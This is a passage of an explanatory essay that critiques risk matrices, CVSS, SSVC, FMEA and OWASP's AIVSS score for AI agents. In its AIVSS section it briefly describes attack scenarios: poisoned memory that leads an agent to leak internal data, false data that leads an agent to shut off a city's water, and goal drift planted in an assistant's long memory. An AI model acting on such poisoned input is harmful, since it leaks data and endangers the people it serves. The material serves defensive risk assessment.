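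The bottom row is the most troubling for catastrophic AI hazards. Cox's rules make the whole row green, so the worst outcome on the scale gets the lowest colour even at a likelihood of 24%. The Australian grid rates a Rare and Severe risk as Medium and an Unlikely and Severe one as High. Cox's theorem rules out both ratings, though a cautious government would want them. A designer therefore has to choose between colours that consistently follow expected harm and colours that draw attention to rare catastrophes. Better spacing reduces this conflict, because fewer serious risks are coloured green when the bottom row stops at 0.001% instead of 25%.

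### Range compression and risk inversion

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks fall in the same cell or level. The other is risk inversion, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

Krisper repeats Cox's example of inversion in MIL-STD-882C, an older version of the US military's safety standard, whose matrix doesn't multiply ratings. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level. An ounce counts as negligible harm, so the first risk is rated Medium. Ten pounds counts as marginal or critical harm, so the second is rated High. But the first machine spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds,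 more than five times as much as the second.

Range compression causes the inversion here. The top frequency level includes both "once a week" and "840 times a week", so the matrix does not capture the difference that matters most and ranks the machines by the size of a single spill.

### When the gravest risks are the least likely

Inversions can become so common that tossing a coin would work better. This can happen when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely.

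Cox's example uses a matrix with only two levels on each scale. A hazard is High risk if both ratings are high, Low if both are low, and Medium otherwise. Suppose the levels divide at 0.5, and the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
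| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Each of the two hazards rated Low is a greater risk than any of the four rated Medium. A manager who used the matrix to pick the greater risk from a Medium and a Low hazard would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures for how common each was and their own judgments of its severity. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. HIV was among the most severe and the rarest, while the very common TT virus did little harm.

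Their matrix nevertheless put the infections in the right order, since both infections it rated above Low had a greater calculated risk than all those it rated Low. Range compression was severe, with risks in the Low group differing by a factor of 1,000. The inversion appeared only when the researchers invented four more hazards to fill a gap in the data. The matrix rated two of these Medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated the TT virus Low, with a risk of 3.

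A negative correlation between likelihood and severity is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a matrix has failed. How often the matrix misleads also depends on where its boundaries are and how quickly likelihood falls as severity rises.

Many lists of AI hazards probably have this negative correlation between likelihood and severity. A developer's risk register might include wrong answers, which happen daily and do little harm, and help with a bioweapon attack, which most assessors would rate as very unlikely but catastrophic. The four invented accidents in the discussion of severity, which range from one death to a million, follow the same pattern, and the accident with the largest expected harm tied for last place when scored.

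Other AI comparisons do not fit this pattern. In the MIT survey, experts' average probabilities of catastrophe would put all 24 risks in one cell of the Saudi matrix, so the matrix could not rank them. A company that compares successive models might find a positive correlation between frequency and severity, because a model with stronger cyber skills could make attacks both more frequent and more damaging. A matrix should rank those models more reliably, since one model would be higher on both scales.

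An AI developer usually cannot run the check that Vatanpour and colleagues ran on blood infections, because it has no recorded frequencies for its worst hazards. It can still check whether the frequent hazards in its risk register tend to be minor and the rare ones severe. If so, it has good reason to distrust any ranking that compares a frequent, minor hazard with a rare, severe one.

### Adding scores and sharing causes

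Managers often want a total for a whole system or department, but scores cannot provide one. Suppose one AI system has three hazards, each with likelihood 2 and severity 3, and another has a single hazard with likelihood 3 and severity 5. The totals are 18 and 15, so the first system looks worse. If the severity levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the totals become 24 and 48, and the second system looks worse.

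IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, includes this limit. Vatanpour and colleagues quote its warning that "risks cannot be aggregated", which means that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Expected harms can be added. If three hazards are expected to cause 2, 5 and 10 injuries a year, the expected total is 17, even if the hazards are related, as long as no injury is counted twice.

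A matrix also assesses each hazard alone, which is a problem when hazards are related. Suppose a company sells ten products that all run on the same AI model, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure this year. The risk register has ten rows, all rated "Unlikely".

| | Failures are independent | One flaw in the model causes every failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
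| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10^17 | 2% |

A reader who assumes that the rows are independent will overestimate the chance that at least one product fails and greatly underestimate the chance that all ten fail at once. The joint failure may be far more severe than ten separate ones, for instance if the products back each other up in a hospital, but it has no row, so nobody has rated it. The company could add a row for "a flaw in the shared model", though it would then have to avoid counting the same harm again in the other ten.

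Shared causes also affect the choice of remedies. Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list until the money runs out conflicts with choosing the best set of remedies when their effects are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a company can afford two of three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working. The first two would each prevent ten injuries, but they rely on the same detection method, so both will work or both will fail. The third would prevent nine injuries and works independently. A priority list would select the first two, leaving a 50% chance that nothing works. Choosing the first and third reduces that chance to 25% and lowers the expected benefit only from 10 injuries prevented to 9.5. Scoring each safeguard separately cannot reflect this reduction in risk, because it depends on which safeguards are combined.

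### Logarithmic scales

Much of the criticism is weaker if the levels have numerical boundaries and each boundary is ten times the one below. An assessor can then add the level numbers instead of multiplying them, as in the National Bureau of Standards' 1979 method, and the sum reflects expected harm. The relabelling argument no longer applies because the numbers are not arbitrary. An assessor who replaced 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would misstate the size of the harm.

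The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of such bands. One likelihood band runs from one chance in 100,000 to one in 10,000 per year at a single site, and one severity band runs from 1 to 10 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Expected harm in the cell where they meet is between 0.00001 and 0.001 deaths a year, a hundredfold range. Despite this wide range, adding each hazard's likelihood and severity level numbers allows some reliable comparisons. If the sums differ by two or more, the hazard with the higher sum is always at least as great a risk, provided the ratings are correct. If they differ by one, the hazard with the higher sum can be the smaller risk, but by no more than a factor of ten.

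This guarantee holds even when one hazard is more likely and the other is more severe, a case where ordinary scores cannot show which risk is greater. For example, a hazard that is one level less likely but three levels more severe than another is certain to be the greater risk.

This works only if the colours follow the sums. The blood-infection matrix had tenfold levels but still produced inversions with the invented hazards, because it gave more weight to severity than the sums did. With levels numbered from 1, the TT virus has a frequency of 6 and a severity of 1, for a sum of 7, yet the matrix rated it below two invented hazards that each have a sum of 6. An organisation may have good reasons to give severity more weight, such as a strong aversion to deaths, but its colours then no longer represent expected harm.

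Several specialists have proposed ways to improve risk matrices. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine recommended logarithmic scales in 2012 to remedy range compression, and that a scheme for drinking-water safety in Alberta calculates each cell's risk from numerical scores for frequency and consequence. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), by the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm, covers how to space the levels and how colours relate to an organisation's aversion to major accidents. It also proposes replacing the cells with a diagram that has continuous scales, which avoids boundary problems because an assessor can plot a risk as a point or as a region that covers the uncertainty.

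The inputs are still hard to estimate for unprecedented AI hazards. An assessor who cannot tell whether an event's probability is one in a thousand or one in a million cannot rely on the guarantee.

### The case for discussion

IEC 31010, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, describes matrices as relatively easy to use and quick at sorting risks into levels of significance. It also states that the scales are hard to define unambiguously, that ratings vary considerably between people, and that risks are difficult to compare across different kinds of consequence. Thomas and colleagues note that the standard still classes the matrix as "strongly applicable" to identifying and analysing risks. It describes most of the faults of matrices but leaves organisations to decide how serious they are.

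Practitioners tend to value matrices for reasons outside Cox's mathematics. Talbot thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. In his example, a group assesses the risk that a leaking pipe will cause someone to slip in an office kitchen. The members first call it unlikely, then find from past reports that there were more than seven such incidents in ten years. They also realise that an injury would lead to an internal review. They raise both ratings, which moves the risk from Very Low to Low. Talbot adds that the company should probably fix the pipe whatever the rating, because a plumber is cheap.

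Talbot argues that most of the flaws in risk matrices arise only when people use them in isolation. He says a matrix should come with a precise description of the risk, clear definitions for each level and a separate comparison of costs and benefits. In a later reply to critics, he says that people rarely use the matrix for the analysis itself, because they first record likelihood and consequence in a register and may or may not look up the pair in a grid afterwards. He also thinks it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list if everything near the top gets attention.

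That last argument is a good answer to complaints about small errors in ranking. It works less well where crossing a boundary between ratings changes what must be done, as in NIST's 2002 guide, which required a corrective plan for a Medium risk but let an official accept a Low one. Talbot also overstates his case when he claims that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, because expected harm ranks hazards correctly whenever the estimates behind it are good. He is right that a calculation will also produce errors when the estimates are poor. Talbot has helped to build a commercial risk platform that produces matrices, so he has an interest in their continued use, and some critics have an interest in selling alternatives.

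Douglas Hubbard and Dylan Evans reject the practitioners' case more completely. In *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), they argue that the benefit users see in scoring methods is probably an illusion in most cases. They criticize judgment-based scoring in general, including how people interpret verbal scales and the errors they make when judging risks. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubbard on information-technology projects, in which 75% of the scores on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. In six of the oil-industry papers, they found that 83% of likelihood ratings avoided the ends of the scale, but only 52% of severity ratings did. If everyone chooses the middle levels, most of the 25 cells in a five-by-five matrix go unused.

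Krisper adds that assessors seldom learn whether their ratings were right, because years can pass between an assessment and the event, and they may have left by then. Satisfaction with a risk workshop is therefore poor evidence that the workshop worked. He acknowledges that quantitative methods also suffer from delayed feedback. For an AI catastrophe, the delay could be indefinite under any method.

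A more practical objection, from a guest article published by Wolters Kluwer, is that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping how an accident could happen and checking that the critical controls are reliable. Talbot's kitchen example partly supports this, because the useful step was reading the incident reports, which the group could have done without a matrix. But without a form to fill in, the group might never have read them. Thomas and colleagues, who want the industry to abandon matrices, accept that any approach that generates some discussion of risks will help, but they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

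### Experiments on reading a matrix

Researchers have tested how well people understand a finished matrix, which is easier to study than whether using one improves decisions. *How people understand risk matrices, and how matrix design can improve their use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Some participants saw risks in a matrix and others read the same information as text.

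The matrix did not always do better than the text, even though its main selling point is easy communication. When the underlying scales were non-linear, people understood a matrix better if its level numbers also grew geometrically, with each number a multiple of the last. Making the cells larger as the risk increased seemed to help too, but less. Neither change affected people's general preference for reducing a risk's impact rather than its likelihood.

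The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix with both features, a form the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the matrix answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, which the centre calls "well over half". They still got seven wrong with a design intended to help them.

These experiments gave readers the likelihood and severity of each risk, so they did not test whether assessors can choose the right cell for a new AI hazard, which is harder.

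### What a matrix can still do

The ratings alone settle only one of the three comparisons between the hazards of the shop's chatbot. The data leak was rated 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, wrong answers about refunds 4 and 2, and the layout that screen readers cannot handle 2 and 3. The leak is higher than the layout problem on both scales, so it ranks above it if the ratings are right. In each of the other two comparisons, one hazard is more likely and the other is more severe. The team can settle these only by estimating how many customers would be affected and the harm to each, or by openly deciding which kind of harm it cares about more.

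A team can use a matrix to pick out hazards that are high on both scales and set aside those that are low on both. It can also note beside each rating the evidence, the period covered and the person responsible. Those notes remain useful even if the organisation later replaces the matrix, because another assessor can estimate a probability from "five leaks in 100 similar systems" but not from a rating of 3 alone.

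The matrix cannot justify a budget because its cells don't show a remedy's cost or effect. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Ball and Watt, who object to treating colours as decisions because the best use of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. A green cell also cannot justify releasing an AI system with a rare but catastrophic failure. Under Cox's rules, the cell would be green however bad the failure was, so the colour adds nothing to the judgment that the failure is unlikely.

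## Formulas that combine more than two ratings

Some scoring systems combine eight or more ratings into one decimal number. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to help decide which software flaws to fix first. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has built a score for AI agents on top of CVSS. Extra ratings can account for more of a system's circumstances, but they make the result harder to question, because a reader who sees only a score of 8.9 cannot tell which judgments produced it.

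### How CVSS scores a software flaw

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes CVSS as a framework for communicating the characteristics and severity of software flaws. FIRST is the US non-profit that owns CVSS. An assessor answers multiple-choice questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether they need a login, and how much confidential information they would get. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10.

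In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed number. When the damage stays within one system, the formula is:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- base score = impact + exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for None, 0.22 for Low and 0.56 for High. The other four terms stand for where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part.

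Suppose a flaw in the shop's chatbot lets any logged-in customer read other customers' addresses. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and requires no action from the victim (0.85). Confidentiality loss is High and the other losses are None. Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and exploitability is 2.84. Their sum, 6.43, rounds up to 6.5, which is Medium.

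Another flaw, just as easy to exploit, is rated Low for all three kinds of loss and scores 6.3. If "Low" were worth 0.25 instead of 0.22, it would score 6.6 and rank above the leak. The order depends on arbitrary numbers, as it does in a risk matrix.

The base score is meant to express severity, not risk. It leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner. CVSS has separate Threat and Environmental ratings for these, and uses the worst-case value for any that an organisation has not filled in. FIRST considers a score with all three groups of ratings "much closer to 'Risk'", and warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. However, the base score is the most easily available, because the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only the base ratings.

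### Expert comparisons in version 4.0

CVSS version 4.0 has eleven base ratings. Sophos, a security company, lists five for how hard the attack is and six for its impact. The impact ratings now cover the flawed system and any other systems separately, which is useful for AI agents because they often have access to many systems. Version 4.0 also rates the skill needed to defeat a defence separately from the conditions an attack depends on. Version 3.1 lowered the score by the same amount whether an attacker had to defeat a security mechanism or repeat the attack until the timing worked.

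The larger change is in how the ratings become a score. The base, threat and environmental ratings have about 15 million possible combinations, far too many for experts to rank. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups and asked experts to compare pairs of groups and judge which was more severe. It then used Elo, the method that ranks chess players from the results of their games, to turn these judgments into a ranking.

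Elo points have a checkable meaning, which is unusual for a severity score. In chess, a player with a 100-point lead is usually expected to score about 64% of the available game points. Here, the gap between two groups of flaws predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated one more severe. But the final scores do not preserve these gaps, because FIRST kept version 3's ranges for compatibility, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for Critical, and compressed the groups to fit the scores available in each range. Five of the more than 30 members of the committee that maintains CVSS marked where the boundaries should fall in the ranking, and FIRST averaged their choices.

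### Whether the formula is justified

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have repeatedly criticised the formula. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports their complaint that too many organisations use base scores to determine risk. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, argued for reform. They object to the formula itself because its maintainers never justified it. The specification gives no reason for multiplying impact by 6.42, or for counting a High loss about two and a half times as much as a Low one.

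*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maintainers of version 3 used their own judgment to assign a set of real flaws to five severity levels. They chose a target range of scores for each level, then devised an equation that put most of the flaws in the right range. Some scores fell outside their target range by up to 0.5 points. The maintainers did not publish enough information for anyone else to repeat the process.

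Mell and colleagues' study is also the maintainers' best reply. Mell works at NIST, and the co-authors include several of the maintainers and Spring, the critic. Twelve maintainers compared 66 combinations of ratings that cover 90% of the flaws in the US database. The researchers merged the answers by a voting method, then looked for scores that fully agreed with the merged answers while staying as close as possible to the formula's. Those scores differed from the formula's by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The researchers concluded that the security community can treat the equation as an "opaque box".

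This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions, but weaker evidence that it measures severity, because the study did not compare scores with the damage that flaws caused. The test was also lenient, because many sets of scores could agree with the merged opinion and the researchers measured how far the formula's scores were from the nearest such set.

### Decision trees instead of a number

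*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, which is CVSS spelled backwards. It uses decision trees instead of arithmetic. An organisation that runs the affected software answers a few questions, including whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed the system is and how an attack would affect the organisation's work and people's safety. Each combination of answers leads to an action: defer the fix, schedule it, do it sooner than usual or do it immediately. Software suppliers use a different tree because they have to decide how urgently to produce a fix.

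In a simplified tree for the shop, the first question might be "Is anyone exploiting this?" If the answer is yes and customers' addresses are exposed, the action is "immediately". A manager who disagrees can point to the branch they think is wrong, which is much easier than arguing that 0.22 should have been 0.25. Renumbering the levels doesn't change the result, because the tree never uses them as numbers.

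The action at the end of each branch is still a judgment, and that judgment can be bad. Trees also grow quickly, since four questions with three possible answers each have 81 combinations. If 40 flaws all end at "immediately", the tree does not rank them.

An organisation can use both CVSS and SSVC. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has rebuilt CVSS 4.0 as a set of decision tables for use with SSVC. The tables give a severity level, such as High, without the numerical scores.

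### A score for AI agents

OWASP calls its system the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). One of its leaders, Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The idea behind it is that the same software flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can plan, use tools and remember than in a passive program. The score starts from the CVSS base score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

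- uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Assessors rate each factor 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

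In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a company's public relations agent uses as its memory. The agent relies on the material and leaks internal information. The uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, so each full factor point adds about 0.41.

| Rating | Value | Origin | Points in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 5.8 | CVSS 4.0 | 5.80 |
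| Autonomy | 1 | Added for agents | 0.41 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | Added for agents | 0.20 |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | 1 | Added for agents | 0.41 |
| Natural-language control, use of context, opacity, self-modification | 1 each | Added for agents | 1.63 |
| Unpredictability, work with other agents | 0.5 each | Added for agents | 0.41 |
| Changing identity | 0 | Added for agents | 0 |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 | Added for agents | Included above |
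| Mitigation factor | 1.00 | Added for agents | No change |
| **Total** | | | **8.86, reported as 8.9 (High)** |

About a third of the score comes from the added factors, and some of that is double counting. The assessor set the CVSS rating for integrity to High because the agent's memory is permanently corrupted, then gave memory a full point because the corruption persists. The full point for self-modification is also doubtful, because OWASP reserves it for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and this agent only retrieves poisoned text. Without that point the score would be 8.4, which is still High.

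### What the uplift does to the ranking

OWASP scored ten scenarios, one for each of its main categories of agent risk. CVSS alone spreads them over four levels, but the uplift puts them all in the top two.

| Level | By CVSS base score | By AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | 3 | 7 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 3 | 3 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Low (0.1–3.9) | 1 | 0 |

For an agent like the one in the example, the formula gives a final score of 7.28 plus 0.27 times the CVSS base score. A one-point difference in CVSS therefore changes the final score by only about a quarter of a point. A flaw that did no damage, and so had a CVSS base score of 0, would still get 7.3, which is rated High.

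In one of the seven Critical scenarios, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. That scenario scores 9.2. Another, in which a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, scores 9.3. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so shutting off a city's water ranks equal to extorting money from a chief executive. CVSS has an optional safety rating in its Supplemental group, but ratings in that group never change the score.

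OWASP is more open about such limits than most publishers of scores. It states that its scores are ordinal, that a step from 5 to 6 does not equal one from 9 to 10, and that the scores should not be averaged. Yet its formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and adds up ten factor ratings, treating a half point for tools as equal to a half point for memory. Both steps require equal intervals, which OWASP says the resulting scores do not have.

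The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score by 0.67 when safeguards are strong, so no flaw in a well-protected agent can score above 6.7, or Medium. A team whose agent could shut off a city's water can therefore avoid a Critical rating by persuading its reviewers that the safeguards are strong. The threat multiplier also lowers the scores of new kinds of attack. In OWASP's scenario in which failures spread from agent to agent, the score drops from 9.4 to 8.3 if nobody has reported an exploit, although a lack of reports is weak evidence that a new kind of attack is unlikely.

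The ten factors are more useful as a checklist. In one scenario, an attacker slowly changes the goals of an assistant with a long memory, and for this reason the scenario scores 7.1 under AIVSS but only 2.1 under CVSS. OWASP advises companies in this position to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This sensible advice resembles the way the US military grades software by how much control it has. A company could follow the advice by reading the list of factors, without calculating a score. OWASP is also working on an SSVC decision tree for AI agents to accompany the score.

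### Multiplying three or four ratings

The capabilities-based risk assessment from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also rates AI systems by what they can do. It appears to multiply four ratings: how critical the system is, how autonomous it is, what permissions it has and how far its impact could spread. One low rating therefore greatly reduces the score. If each rating ran from 1 to 4, an agent rated 1 for autonomy and 4 for everything else would score 64 out of 256. That might be fair if a person really checked every action, and badly wrong if the person approved them all without looking.

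Engineers have long multiplied ratings in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding the ways a product or process could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. This number ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 distinct values, so each value represents about eight combinations of ratings on average. If the shop used FMEA on its chatbot, a data leak might score 9 × 2 × 4 = 72, and a wrong answer about refunds might also score 3 × 8 × 3 = 72.

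Krisper points out that the severity scale puts annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and safety failures on a single list from 1 to 10. He also asks whether a hazard is any less severe just because someone can detect it. In a factory it partly is, because an inspector who finds a cracked part can keep it out of the car. For an AI agent, the answer depends on when the detection happens. A monitor that stops a harmful command before it runs and one that reports a deleted database a second after the deletion might both get a good detection rating, but only the first prevents the damage.

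The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the product with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings and gives severity the most weight. In 2020, researchers at Google and the Partnership on AI proposed FMEA as part of internal audits of AI systems. An auditor who adopts FMEA now could use the table instead of the product.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, engineers add ratings instead of multiplying them. As Krisper explains, they rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation and how well drivers could control it. All three scales are roughly logarithmic, so adding the ranks makes sense, as it did in the National Bureau of Standards' 1979 method. The total determines how strict the development process must be, from A to D. But the boundaries between ratings can be unclear.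 One exposure level covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers "once a month or more often", so a situation that occurs six times a year could go in either. Krisper notes that moving a borderline hazard from D to C can halve the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to argue for the lower level.

### Comparing AI scores with incidents

Nobody appears to have published a check of any AI score of this kind against real incidents. OWASP bases its ten worked examples on scenarios. It calls the limit on how far safeguards can lower a score "a provisional anchor", set by consensus among the framework's designers. It plans to adjust the limit as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

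Researchers can run such a check on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given software flaw within the next 30 days, by comparing its estimates with the attacks that follow. An AIVSS score of 8.9 is not a prediction about any period, so no single outcome could prove it wrong. Researchers could still test the ranking by scoring several hundred agents in advance and checking whether those with higher scores had more or worse incidents. They would have to allow for the owners' reactions, because a company that sees a Critical score may add safeguards, and its agent may then have fewer incidents than one rated Medium.

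Testing whether separate teams give an agent the same score would be quicker, and Murphy and Matthews' method needs the same test. OWASP's own example includes a doubtful point for self-modification, which suggests that teams would not always agree.
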